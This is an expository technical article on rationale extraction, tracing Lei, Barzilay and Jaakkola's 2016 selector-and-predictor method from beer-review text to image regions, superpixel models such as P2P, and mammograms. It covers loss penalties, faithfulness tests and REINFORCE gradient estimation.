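# Selecting image regions as rationales for predictions: from text spans to mammograms

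## How rationale extraction works on text, and its first use on mammograms

Rationale extraction is a machine-learning method for building models that show which part of an input a prediction is based on. The model's first stage selects a small part of the input, called the *rationale*, such as a phrase in a product review. The second stage makes a prediction from the rationale alone.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the method in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* for neural networks that process text. The networks in their paper each have over 300,000 adjustable numbers, and a person inspecting those numbers would learn almost nothing about why one review led to a five-star rating and another to two stars. This is a serious drawback in medicine, where a prediction may determine which treatment is chosen. By October 2016, the same group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology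 (MIT) was already trying the method on mammograms, using sections of an image instead of phrases.

### Choosing words, then predicting from them

Suppose the task is to predict how many stars a reviewer gave a beer for its appearance. One review in the paper contains the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and also discusses the aroma and whether the beer is true to its style. A good rationale for the appearance rating would include little besides that phrase.

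The *selector* (which the paper calls the "generator") chooses which words to keep. It is a recurrent network, which processes text word by word while updating a running summary. It processes the review once forwards and once backwards, so its output at each word reflects the whole review. From that output it computes a probability of keeping the word, then randomly keeps or drops the word according to that probability. The result for a review of l words is a *mask*, a list z = (z_1, …, z_l) with a 1 for each kept word and a 0 for each dropped one.

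In the simpler version of the selector the draws are independent of each other once the review is given:

p(z | x) = p(z_1 | x) · p(z_2 | x) · … · p(z_l | x)

Here x stands for the review. Lei and colleagues point out that this version cannot choose a phrase as a unit, or skip a word because it has already kept the same word elsewhere. They therefore built another version in which the probability of keeping each word also depends on the draws before it.

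The *predictor* ("encoder" in the paper) is a separate recurrent network. It receives only the kept words and returns a rating scaled between 0 and 1.

The training data consist of reviews and their star ratings, with no marks showing which phrases matter. The selector learns where the evidence is indirectly, from how close the predictor comes to the reviewer's rating when given only the selected words. Earlier work on rationales relied on people to mark the relevant passages. Byron Wallace of Northeastern University called not needing these marks "a very nice property" in MIT News' *Making computers explain themselves*. His own group had a related model at the same conference that did need them. Doing without marked passages matters even more for medical images, because a radiologist's time costs far more than that of someone who can mark beer reviews.

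### The loss and its two penalties

For one review and one mask, the quantity that training tries to make small is

cost = ‖ỹ − y‖² + λ1‖z‖ + λ2 Σ|z_t − z_(t−1)|

where ỹ is the predicted rating and y the true one. Barzilay (2017), in *Moving Beyond Supervised Realm*, a conference talk, labels the three terms sufficiency, sparsity and coherency.

The squared error ‖ỹ − y‖² is large when the kept words do not contain enough information to predict the rating. If it were the only term, the selector could keep everything. The term λ1‖z‖ prevents this. Since z consists of zeros and ones, ‖z‖ is the number of kept words, and each adds λ1 to the loss. The last term compares each entry of the mask with the one before it and adds λ2 wherever the mask switches between keeping and dropping words. An unbroken phrase in the middle of a review has two switches, one at each end, however long it is, while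 four isolated words have eight.

In the experiments on beer reviews, λ1 lay between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ2 was twice λ1. With λ1 = 0.0003, the penalty for selecting a phrase of four adjacent words is 4 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0024. If the same four words are scattered through the review, the penalty is 4 × 0.0003 + 8 × 0.0006 = 0.0060. A prediction that is off by half a star on the five-star scale is off by 0.1 after rescaling, which adds 0.01 to the loss when squared. Selecting the four-word phrase therefore lowers the total loss if it saves the predictor from an error of more than about a quarter of a star. An isolated word has to reduce the error more to justify its selection, because its penalty is 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 per word in the phrase.

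Experimenters control how much text is selected by choosing λ1 and λ2, because the loss does not define a right amount. Lei and colleagues chose values that made the rationales neither very long nor very short. A rationale's length therefore depends more on these settings than on how much evidence the review contained.

The mask is random, so training minimizes the average loss over all the masks the selector might draw. Computing that average exactly is infeasible because a review of 145 words, the average length in the data, has more than 10^43 possible masks. Lei and colleagues instead drew a few masks per review and used them to estimate how to adjust the selector, a technique that has its own problems on images. The two networks train together from the start, so the predictor learns to read fragments while the selector learns to choose fragments that this predictor can use. The rationales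 were poor in the first passes through the data but improved quickly after some exploration.

### How a rationale differs from a saliency map

The more familiar way to explain a network's output, especially for images, is a *saliency map*, a heat map that scores the importance of each pixel or word. A separate procedure usually computes the map after training, for a model that had access to the entire input. The map can therefore be wrong about which parts the model used. A rationale, by contrast, comes before the prediction and limits the input that the predictor receives.

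Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* that a model's accuracy usually drops when it receives only the part of an input that an after-the-fact method highlights, because the model has trained only on complete inputs. In rationale extraction, the predictor trains on fragments from the beginning.

Attention, the main baseline in the 2016 experiments, falls somewhere in between. An attention model learns a weight for every word and predicts from the weighted average of its internal states. The weights are part of the computation, unlike a heat map made afterwards. But words with small weights still contribute a little, and the internal state at each word also contains information about its neighbours, so the model might not make the same prediction from the highest-weighted words alone.

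Four terms help to keep apart the things that one might ask of a selected region or phrase.

*Sufficiency* means that the selected part alone yields nearly the same prediction as the whole input. The squared error in the loss encourages sufficiency, which is easy to measure. Lei and colleagues found that a predictor given only a small share of the words had nearly as low an error as their best network given the full text.

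*Exclusion* means that the input without the selected part no longer supports the prediction. The 2016 loss has no term that encourages this. If a reviewer praises a beer's colour in the first sentence and again in the last, the length penalty favours selecting only one of the two passages, and the rest of the review still supports five stars. Liu and colleagues use "certification of exclusion" to mean a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction, which can hold even when those words would support the same prediction on their own.

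*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation marks what the model used, and *plausibility* is the degree to which it looks right to a human expert. An explanation can have either one without the other. Suppose a network bases its prediction on the style of the scanner's label in the corner of the image. A heat map over the tumour would look convincing but be unfaithful, while a rationale consisting of the label would be faithful, though a radiologist would rightly find it absurd.

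Liu and colleagues argue that faithfulness has to come first and that rationale extraction guarantees it by construction, so the remaining work is on plausibility. This seems too generous, because although the predictor sees only the rationale, the selector reads the whole input, and its choice of words can itself convey the answer. In one of their examples, a model correctly classified a review as negative from a single hyphen. More generally, *An Analysis of Neural Rationale Models and Influence Functions*, an MIT thesis, urges caution about calling a result interpretable when the explanation looks understandable but the method that produced it is opaque. If a model predicts five stars, the rationale shows which words the predictor received, but not why the selector, another neural network, picked them.

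### The test on beer reviews

The main experiment used about 1.58 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. Reviewers there rate appearance, smell, palate (how the beer feels in the mouth) and taste separately, and add an overall score. For 994 of the reviews, people had labelled each sentence with the aspects it covers. Lei and colleagues used these labels only to check the rationales, not for training.

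People who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell as well, and the ratings for any two aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%. A model could therefore predict the appearance rating quite well from a sentence about flavour, and the loss would not penalize this. Before training, the researchers selected reviews in which the other ratings were poor predictors of the one of interest, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect. They left out taste, which still had a correlation of more than 50% with the overall score after this selection.

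The table gives each method's precision, which is the percentage of its selected words that lay in a sentence labelled with the right aspect. The share of the text that the method selected is in brackets. The linear classifier is a support vector machine, an older technique that here scores single words and pairs of words.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 38.3% (13%) | 21.6% (7%) | 24.9% (7%) |
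| Attention | 80.6% (13%) | 88.4% (7%) | 65.3% (7%) |
| Selector, independent draws | 94.8% (13%) | 93.8% (7%) | 79.3% (7%) |
| Selector, draws that depend on earlier ones | 96.3% (14%) | 95.1% (7%) | 80.2% (7%) |

In a review of average length, 14% is about twenty words and 7% about ten. Both selectors outperform attention by a wide margin on every aspect, especially appearance and palate. The more elaborate selector gains at most 1.5 points over the simple one. Precision also depends on how much text the selector keeps. *Interpretable Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Lei, 2017), a doctoral thesis that repeats the experiment, reports precision for appearance at several settings. With independent draws, precision was 97.4% when the selector kept 6% of the words and 92.9% when it kept 16%. Comparisons between methods are therefore meaningful only at similar selection rates,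 which is why the original experiment used matched rates.

These numbers are strong for a model that had no marked phrases to learn from, but they measure something rather modest. A word counted as correct if it appeared in a sentence about the right aspect, so "the" or a comma in such a sentence scored as well as "ruby". Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the labels cover sentences while the selections are words. The labels also record what a sentence is about, not which words justify the rating. MIT News claimed more than this when it presented a match with the annotations as proof that the system had found the same basis for judgment as the human annotator. Finally, precision does not measure how many relevant sentences the selector missed.

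The filtering of the data is a further reason for caution, because it removed much of the correlation that would otherwise have made a sentence about flavour useful for predicting appearance. On the filtered data, a selector that picks whatever text predicts the rating will mostly pick from the right sentence. It probably would not do so on the unfiltered reviews, since there would then have been little reason to filter them. With medical data, one can seldom discard nine tenths of the cases to remove an unwanted correlation.

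A smaller experiment needed no labels for the rationales. The task was to find earlier questions on the technical forum AskUbuntu that were similar to a new one, scored by mean average precision, which measures how high the truly similar questions come in a ranked list. On the test set, the score was 53.0 with the full body of each question, 54.6 with a rationale of 11.6% of the words, and 60.0 with the title alone. The selector's short extracts therefore did slightly better than the full text, though not as well as the title, which the person asking had written as a summary. This is a fairly clean test of sufficiency, but it doesn't show whether a human reader would have picked the same words.

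### From pathology reports to mammograms

In October 2016, shortly before the conference, MIT News described two applications that the group had not published. In the first, the system had learned to extract the text that explained the diagnosis from thousands of pathology reports on breast biopsies. The second used mammograms, "where the first module extracts sections of images rather than segments of text". The article gives no other details of the mammogram system's design.

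Lei (2017), in the thesis defence slides *Interpretable Neural Models for NLP*, describes a model that had to tell from a pathology report whether a given condition was present. The reports were more than 1,000 words each, with several thousand for every category. The slides give F-scores, which combine precision and recall, of 98% for invasive ductal carcinoma, 97% for lobular carcinoma in situ and 84% for lymphovascular invasion (tumour cells in small vessels). These scores measure the category predictions. The slides include report texts as examples but no measure of how good the rationales were. Such reports are also an easy case, since a pathologist has already put the finding into words and the selector only has to locate it.

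A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast and contains no such sentence. Most people who have one taken for screening have no symptoms. *Deep learning for clinical mammography screening* (Locascio, 2017), a master's thesis that Barzilay supervised, cites randomized studies in which screening reduced deaths from breast cancer among women aged 40 to 74, especially those over 50. A standard examination includes two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. The two views help a radiologist tell a real mass from tissue that merely overlaps in one view.

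In the 2019 lecture *Machine Learning for Mammography*, Yala, a member of Barzilay's group, says that of 1,000 patients screened, perhaps 100 return for more images, about 20 of those have a biopsy, and five or six turn out to have cancer. Each image measures some 3,200 by 2,600 pixels, and the cancer in it may take up 50 by 50, or about 0.03% of the image. One word is about 0.7% of an average beer review, so the region a selector must find on a mammogram can be more than twenty times smaller than a single word, as a share of the whole input.

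Searches of the web and preprint archives found no later publication of the mammogram work that MIT News mentioned. The group's other documents suggest that it made little progress. In February 2017, Lei listed supporting image regions for image classification among the directions for future research, and the defence slides from January list "vision" under the same heading. The mammogram results that Barzilay showed in the 2017 talk came from ordinary networks that classify an image without selecting regions. One of them estimated breast density, the proportion of fibrous to fatty tissue, and was right in 88% of cases; human readers agreed with each other in 86%. For this task, the group had shrunk images of roughly 3,000 by 3,000 pixels to 256 by 256. Density can still be estimated at that size because it is a property of the whole breast, but a cancer 50 pixels wide would shrink to about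 four pixels.

The talk's other task was to predict the BI-RADS category, the code with which radiologists record whether a mammogram needs follow-up. The networks reached an AUC of 61%. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so random guessing would give 50%. Barzilay noted that the result was in line with what others had reported. The low AUC may also explain why the selector did not lead to anything, although none of the documents gives a reason. A selector learns only from the predictor's errors, and when the predictor does little better than chance, those errors carry little information about where to look. On the next slide, Barzilay asked whether text could help to focus attention, and showed a radiologist's report that names the part of the breast where each finding lies.

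By 2019 the group was classifying whole mammograms, using only a label for whether cancer was found within a year. Yala told students that the team did not try to detect regions, partly because its aim was triage, which meant identifying the examinations that were almost certainly healthy. The team wanted to give radiologists less to look at, and drawing boxes on the images would have added more. Other groups built mammogram classifiers that do select regions, including one from New York University described in *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020).

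## From words to image regions

A selector for text makes about 145 keep-or-drop decisions for an average beer review, one for each word. Most of the words mean something even in isolation; "ruby", for example, suggests a colour wherever it appears. The mammograms that Shen and colleagues used have 5.65 million pixels each (2,944 × 1,920). A single pixel has no meaning of its own, because it records only a level of brightness, and the same level can occur in a tumour and in healthy tissue. Extracting rationales from images therefore requires a unit larger than the pixel, or some other way to make a selection of pixels meaningful.

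### Pixels, patches and superpixels

*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), a study of explanations for biological images, treats pixels as by-products of digital imaging because someone shown a single pixel cannot tell where in the image it came from or what it depicts. Neighbouring pixels also have nearly the same brightness, so removing one changes almost nothing, whereas removing the word "not" from a sentence can reverse its meaning.

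The simplest larger unit is the *patch*, a square from a fixed grid. Shen and colleagues use patches of 256 × 256 pixels, though their model does not restrict them to a grid. At that size, a mammogram has room for 11 rows and 7 columns of patches, with a strip 128 pixels wide left over along two sides. The selector then makes 77 decisions, about half as many as for a beer review. Each patch is large enough to show a recognizable piece of tissue.

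A grid's lines fall in the same places whatever the image shows. A cancer 50 pixels wide has roughly a 35% chance of lying across a grid line. If it falls inside one patch, it fills less than 4% of it, so even a perfect selection is almost entirely other tissue. Smaller patches would fit the cancer more tightly but would cut through it more often. *InfoMask* (Asgari Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues, 2019), a paper on locating disease in chest X-rays, lists the difficulty of finding a good window size among the main drawbacks of window-based methods.

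A *superpixel* is a group of adjacent, similar pixels that the selector keeps or drops together. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes the most common algorithm for making them, SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering). SLIC spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the image and describes each pixel by three numbers for colour and two for position. Each pixel joins the centre it most resembles on these five numbers, each centre moves to the average of its pixels, and the two steps repeat. This produces a few hundred compact regions whose borders tend to follow the edges of objects. On a grey mammogram, brightness would replace the three colour values.

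Superpixels fit the content better than a grid does, but pixels of similar brightness don't necessarily share a medical meaning. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues warn that masks made of superpixels may miss fine details. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation* argues that little information is lost, since these algorithms tend to divide an image into more pieces than necessary. The loss depends on the size of the pieces compared with the finding. A hundred superpixels on a mammogram would average 56,500 pixels each, nearly as many as a 256-pixel patch. Bringing the average down to the 2,500 pixels of a small cancer would take about 2,260 superpixels, and microcalcifications, the tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer, are smaller still.

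### From length and continuity to area and boundary

The 2016 penalties on selected words and on switches both carry over to two dimensions:

cost = prediction error + λ1 · A + λ2 · B

A is the share of the image that the selected regions cover. B is the number of pairs of neighbouring regions in which the selector keeps one and drops the other. Two patches are neighbours if they share a side.

Suppose the selector keeps six of the 77 patches on the 11 × 7 grid, or 7.8% of the area. If they form a 2 × 3 block away from the edge, its perimeter is ten patch sides, so B = 10. If no two of the six share a side and none is on the edge, each has four dropped neighbours, so B = 24. The area penalty is the same in both cases, and only the boundary penalty favours the block.

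The boundary penalty in text is the same for long and short phrases, but in images it grows with the size of the region. A 4 × 6 block, for example, has 20 boundary pairs. The penalty also depends on shape. Six patches in a straight line have 14 pairs, while six along a diagonal, touching only at their corners, have 24, the same as if they were scattered.

This could do harm on mammograms. Shen and colleagues note that microcalcifications are common in both benign and malignant findings, but strongly suggest malignancy when distributed along a duct. If the duct runs diagonally across the grid, the penalty treats this pattern as six unrelated spots. The penalty is also biased towards the border of the image, where patches have fewer neighbours. The 2 × 3 block has only five pairs in a corner, where a scanner's label might be. Counting everything beyond the border as dropped would remove this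 bias.

Some image models use an area penalty alone. Shen and colleagues, for example, penalize the sum of the values in the map from which their model chooses patches. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested such a penalty on pixel-level masks, using chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia. With only an area-type penalty, the masks were scattered, and just 11% of the selected area lay inside the boxes that people had drawn around the disease. The team's own method, InfoMask, instead limits how much information about the image can pass through the mask. It produced connected regions, with 44% of their area inside the boxes.

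The two versions detected pneumonia about equally well, with accuracies of 81.7% and 82.5%, so prediction error alone would have given little reason to prefer the connected masks. However, InfoMask's regions missed 80% of the boxed area. Its mask also applies to an internal layer of the network, where each position already contains information about its surroundings, so the predictor can also receive information from outside the selected region.

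### P2P: selecting superpixels

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, base a rationale model on superpixels. They argue that people recognize objects by their parts, so a selection meant for people should also consist of parts. Their model, P2P, learns from image labels alone, without object outlines.

P2P first scales each image to 224 × 224 pixels, and SLIC divides it into about 100 superpixels of roughly 500 pixels each. The selector scores every pixel and averages the scores within each superpixel, which lets it handle regions that differ from one image to the next. It converts the averages into probabilities of keeping each superpixel and samples a mask from them. Dropped regions turn black, and the predictor classifies what remains. The choice of SLIC seems to matter little, since replacing it with the Watershed algorithm changed accuracy and agreement with the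 object's outline by less than two percentage points on the two datasets tested.

**The area threshold.** The expected share of the image that the selector keeps is

p̄ = (p_1·|R_1| + … + p_D·|R_D|) / (H·W)

where p_j is the probability of keeping superpixel j, |R_j| is its number of pixels, and H·W is the number of pixels in the image. Vandenhirtz and Vogt weight by pixels because a penalty on the number of regions would encourage the selector to choose large ones. The penalty is −log(1 − p̄) if p̄ exceeds a threshold τ, and zero otherwise. They multiply it by 10, so with τ at 20%, a selector that expects to keep half the image pays about 6.9, and one that expects to keep 19% pays nothing. In the 2016 loss every additional word costs something. P2P's selector has an allowance that it can use up freely.

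**Which parts go together.** The more elaborate text selector made each decision depend on the decisions about earlier words. An image has no reading order, so P2P relates every superpixel to every other. The selector gives each superpixel j a short list of three learned numbers, E_j, and the covariance of two superpixels is the dot product of their lists:

Σ_jk = E_j · E_k

The scores that determine the probabilities come from a normal distribution with this covariance. If two superpixels have similar lists, their scores rise and fall together, and the predictor tends to receive both or neither. If the dot product of their lists is negative, one tends to appear without the other. With 100 superpixels, the covariance table has 10,000 entries. With the same image's 50,176 pixels, it would have about 2.5 billion, so this part of the model depends on units larger than pixels.

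P2P has no penalty on neighbouring pairs. Each superpixel is already compact, and the covariance can link parts whether or not they touch, which might suit findings that are spread out. But Vandenhirtz and Vogt did not report a version without the covariance, so it isn't clear how much the covariance contributes.

**Revealing more until the predictor is certain.** Some images are easy to classify from one small part and others require a lot of context, so no single threshold suits them all. During training, P2P therefore draws a new threshold τ between 5% and 100% for each image and gives it to the selector as an additional input. To classify a new image, it starts with a low threshold and raises it in steps until the predictor assigns some class a probability of at least δ. The stopping rule depends only on the highest probability, not on which class has it. If the rule fixed the class beforehand,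 the final mask would no longer be the true basis of the prediction.

On COCO-10, a set of photographs that each show one of ten kinds of object, such as beds, clocks or trains, P2P revealed 21% of the image on average with δ = 0.8 and reached 82.9% accuracy. With δ = 0.99, it revealed 42% and accuracy rose to 89.5%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, P2P revealed 73% of the image with δ = 0.99, so its selection excluded only about a quarter of the image.

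The stopping rule improves on the text model, where the length of a rationale mostly reflected the penalties. In P2P, a large rationale is a sign that the image was hard to classify. However, the user still has to choose δ, and a predictor can be wrong even when it is certain.

### An even mask that explains nothing

The paper's most important result comes from a control with no selector. Vandenhirtz and Vogt masked images with a fixed pattern of evenly spaced pixels and trained a predictor on what was left. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the predictor classified 94.56% of images correctly with 80% of each image hidden, compared with 95.79% for a network that received the whole image.

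This pattern does very well on the usual criteria for a rationale because it is small and nearly sufficient. But it is the same for every image, so it cannot explain why one photograph is classified as a ship and another as a frog. It simply keeps a coarse copy of the entire picture. A text selector cannot take this shortcut, because keeping every fifth word of a review does not produce a coarse copy of the review.

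The CIFAR-10 figure overstates the case somewhat. The original images are 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them to a width of 224 turns each pixel into a 7 × 7 square. A pattern that keeps one pixel in five leaves about ten of those 49, so it removes almost no information. ImageNet-9, a selection of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, provides a better test because its images have real detail at this size. There, an even mask that kept 30% of the pixels reached 93.89%, against 94.45% for the whole image. On COCO-10 the loss was larger, from 89.36% to 86.79% with 40% of the pixels. On all three datasets, a model that selects individual pixels can keep the area penalty low and still allow accurate predictions without locating any particular region.

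A more disturbing problem with pixels is that a network can classify images accurately from pixels that people can barely interpret. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, took networks trained on complete CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly masked the pixels that mattered least to the network's confidence, until 5% were left, or about 51 pixels per image. One type of network classified the remaining pixels with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for full images. Four people who tried the same task on a sample got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%.

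The chosen pixels were peculiar to the network that chose them, as a second network of the same design, trained separately on full images, classified only 25.8% of the remnants correctly. But new networks trained on the remnants reached about 95% accuracy, compared with about 50% for new networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels, so the remnants were not simply coarse copies of the images. Carter and colleagues take the 95% result as proof that the chosen pixels contain genuine statistical patterns of the dataset. That inference is not secure, because a network that had processed the whole image picked the pixels, and their positions may themselves convey the class.

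Carter and colleagues also found that misclassified images needed fewer pixels than correctly classified ones to reach a given level of confidence. They did not study P2P, but the finding is a reason for caution about its stopping rule. If P2P behaves the same way, some of its smallest rationales will be for incorrect predictions.

### Dimming a region does not remove it

P2P's masks are all-or-nothing. Zhang, Lee and Wang (2024), in *Comprehensive Attribution*, chose differently for their model COMET, which gives each pixel a value s between 0 and 1 and blends the pixel with the average value q of the dataset:

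masked pixel = s · x + (1 − s) · q

COMET also has a third network, trained beforehand on whole images, which tries to classify the image from the part the selector left out. Penalizing the selector when this network succeeds directly encourages exclusion, which the 2016 loss did not do. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, COMET reached 94.3% on ImageNet-9, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary network of the same type as its predictor. One limitation they list is that a single level of sparsity is hard to apply to images whose objects differ in size, a problem that P2P's stopping rule addresses.

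The weakness is the blending. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness 200 and 100, the dataset average is 120, and the selector gives both pixels s = 0.1, they become 128 and 118. The area now looks almost uniform to a person, but the difference between the pixels has only shrunk from 100 to 10, and a network can learn to amplify it.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt tested this by inverting COMET's mask before it reached the predictor, so that the mask dimmed the regions marked as important and left the rest bright. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first column gives the share of the image that the even mask kept, which roughly matches the share P2P revealed on average.

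| Dataset | Whole image | Even pixel mask | COMET | COMET, inverted | P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (20%) | 95.79 | 94.56 | 94.35 | 95.07 | 94.45 |
| COCO-10 (40%) | 89.36 | 86.79 | 88.43 | 87.98 | 89.53 |
| ImageNet-9 (30%) | 94.45 | 93.89 | 94.12 | 94.27 | 94.42 |
| ImageNet (50%) | 71.22 | 70.66 | 70.90 | 69.70 | 68.70 |

Inverting the mask lowered COMET's accuracy by at most 1.2 points and raised it on two of the four datasets. Vandenhirtz and Vogt conclude that COMET's predictions do not depend on the regions it highlights. It is unclear from the paper whether the predictor had trained with inverted masks. If it had, it could have learned to recognize dimmed objects. Either way, the dimmed regions still contained enough information to classify the image, so a COMET mask does not guarantee that the predictor ignored the darkened regions. Another test, the insertion test,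 adds the highest-ranked pixels to a black image. On COCO-10, adding the top 40% restored COMET's original prediction only 60% of the time, which also suggests that the predictor relies on lower-ranked pixels.

P2P doesn't do especially well in the table either. It matches the accuracy of using the whole image on COCO-10 and ImageNet-9, but on CIFAR-10 it does no better than the even mask, and on ImageNet it does two points worse. Accuracy evidently can't distinguish meaningful selections from meaningless ones, so the comparison has to include where the selected regions lie.

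### How much of the selection lies on the object

Vandenhirtz and Vogt measured localization using object outlines that were not used in training. Their score is the share of the selected area that lies within the outline. It does not require the mask to cover the whole object, which suits a method meant to select as little as possible.

On COCO-10, P2P scored 47.0% and COMET came second with 36.4%, while a random selection would score 25.5%. On ImageNet-9, P2P scored 69.3%, COMET 63.7% and a random selection 38.5%. REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random masks so that the selector cannot pass it the answer, came third on ImageNet-9 with 56.1%. InfoMask, which had produced compact regions on chest X-rays, matched P2P's accuracy, but its scores of 26.0% on COCO-10 and 38.6% on ImageNet-9 were almost the same as chance. Its pixel-level masks had apparently become something like the even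 pattern.

A score of 47.0% means that more than half of what P2P selected was not the object. Part of the reason is that the objects fill only about a quarter of the average COCO-10 image. Masks that all covered 40% of the image could not score above roughly 64%, even if they included every pixel of every object. Context is another reason. After looking through P2P's masks, Vandenhirtz and Vogt suspected that pillows and teddy bears helped to identify beds, and street lights to identify cars. If the predictor uses such things, a faithful rationale should include them, even though this lowers its localization score.

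To exclude this possibility, they also used BAM, a dataset made by pasting objects into unrelated scenes, so that only the object can indicate the label. P2P lost almost all of its lead there, scoring 83.0% to COMET's 82.9%. So on the dataset where the right answer is known most exactly, choosing superpixels located the object no better than dimming pixels did. The case for P2P rests more on its binary masks, which remove dropped regions completely, than on locating objects more accurately.

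### Does the same hold for medical images?

All these experiments used everyday photographs or composites of them. P2P as published would not work on a screening mammogram, because scaling the image to 224 pixels would shrink a small cancer to a speck inside a much larger superpixel.

The even mask would probably do worse on mammograms as well. In *High-Resolution Breast Cancer Screening with Multi-View Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geras, Wolfson and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 886,000 mammogram images and got the best results at the original resolution. They reason that objects in photographs are large and recognizable from their overall shape, while the decisive sign on a mammogram may be visible only in full detail. *SCREENet* (2020) reports an average AUC of 0.906 for predicting the radiologist's BI-RADS category from full-resolution synthetic mammograms, which are flat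 images computed from a three-dimensional scan. Halving the resolution, which leaves a quarter of the pixels, lowered the AUC to 0.868, and reducing it further lowered the AUC to 0.817. Shrinking an image differs slightly from masking it evenly, but both lose fine detail. An AUC of 0.868 is still high, so a mask that explains nothing could score fairly well on mammograms too.

The closest medical tests remove anatomy instead of evenly spaced pixels. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on about 93,000 chest X-rays in several versions: complete, with only the lungs, and with the lungs removed. Networks trained and tested on the same version all did well. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93, even with the whole rectangle containing the lungs blacked out. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex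 and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72, so these factors do not fully account for the result.

Networks trained on complete X-rays also performed better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone. For effusion, pneumonia and collapsed lung tissue, some results on the lungs alone were close to chance or below it. This may be partly because the fluid of an effusion can lie outside the outline of the lungs, and because the networks had never trained on images with black areas. But a region far from the suspected disease can clearly be enough for a correct prediction on this dataset, and training on it would not teach a selector to avoid such a region.

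The same team got a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. On photographs of the retina, the AUC was 0.78 with the disc alone, 0.68 with the full image and 0.58 without the disc. It fell to 0.44 when a black rectangle covered the disc and its surroundings. The medically relevant region was sufficient, and the rest of the image contained little useful information, although the dataset had only 1,345 images.

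*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks adapted to sort brain-tumour MRI scans into four classes. Removing everything outside the brain lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 points, while removing the brain lowered it to between 25.8% and 40.3%, where guessing would give 25%. By this test, the networks relied on the brain. But a simple classifier trained on the features of general-purpose networks that had not been adapted to the task reached 84.1% to 88.5% from the background alone. The background therefore contained most of the information needed to classify the scans, although the adapted networks did not depend on it. Whether a region satisfies exclusion thus depends on the predictor as well as the region.

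The closest evidence for breast images comes from ultrasound. *Beyond Classification* (2026) passed complete images, lesions alone and backgrounds alone through the same network and used the silhouette score (maximum 1) to measure how cleanly the network's internal features separated the classes. The score was 0.751 for complete images, 0.631 for backgrounds and 0.250 for lesions. The paper attributes this to shortcuts the network had learned in the background.

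That may be right, but cutting out a lesion leaves a hole with the lesion's outline, and irregular outlines are one of the signs of breast cancer. The "background" images may therefore have contained some of the evidence they were supposed to lack. Sourget and colleagues used rectangles alongside exact outlines for this reason. Choosing the unit for a rationale involves the same trade-off. Superpixels can follow the edge of a lesion closely, but a mask that does so still shows the lesion's shape even if every pixel inside it is black.

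## Training a selector from image-level labels

Hospital records usually give one result per examination, such as whether a biopsy found cancer, without marking the location on the image. A selector trained on such records has to learn which regions to select from the predictor's errors alone, as the 2016 text model did with star ratings. Neural networks usually learn from errors through gradients, but the selector's keep-or-drop decision prevents gradients from passing back from the predictor to the selector.

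### Why the gradient stops at the mask

The gradient for one of a network's adjustable numbers is the rate at which the loss changes as that number changes. Training moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the predictor, whose output shifts slightly whenever its numbers do. But suppose the selector gives a patch a score of 0.80 and keeps every patch that scores above zero. If the score rises to 0.81, the predictor still receives the same image and the loss stays the same, so the gradient is zero. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) point out in *The Concrete Distribution* that the derivative of a hard choice is zero everywhere except where the choice flips, where it is undefined.

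If the selector keeps a patch at random, with probability p, the average loss changes smoothly with p. But the exact average covers every possible mask, and a mammogram divided into 77 patches has 2^77 of them, or about 10^23, so training can only estimate the average from a few masks.

### Learning from random draws

Suppose a patch shows part of a tumour and the selector keeps it with probability p = 0.6. The loss is 0.2 with the patch and 0.7 without it, so the average loss is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. The true gradient of this average with respect to p is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. Since it is negative, training should raise p.

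Lei and colleagues estimated such gradients with the *score-function* method, also called REINFORCE. It needs only the cost of the mask that the selector happened to draw:

estimate = cost × derivative of log P(draw) with respect to p

The derivative is 1/0.6 for keeping the patch and −1/0.4 for dropping it. A draw that keeps the patch gives 0.2/0.6 = +0.33, and one that drops it gives −0.7/0.4 = −1.75. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to −0.5, so the method is unbiased, but their standard deviation is about 1.02, twice the size of the gradient. The more common draw has the wrong sign, so 60% of the time, training makes the selector less likely to keep a useful patch.

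The usual remedy is to subtract a fixed number, the *baseline*, from the loss. This leaves the average estimate unchanged because the two derivatives average to zero.

| Baseline | Estimate if kept | Estimate if dropped | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.33 | −1.75 | −0.5 | 1.02 |
| 0.4 | −0.33 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.5 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0.4, both draws move p in the right direction. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 4 draws, compared with about 104 without a baseline. A baseline of 0.5 would remove the noise entirely, but finding it requires knowing both costs, which would make estimation unnecessary.

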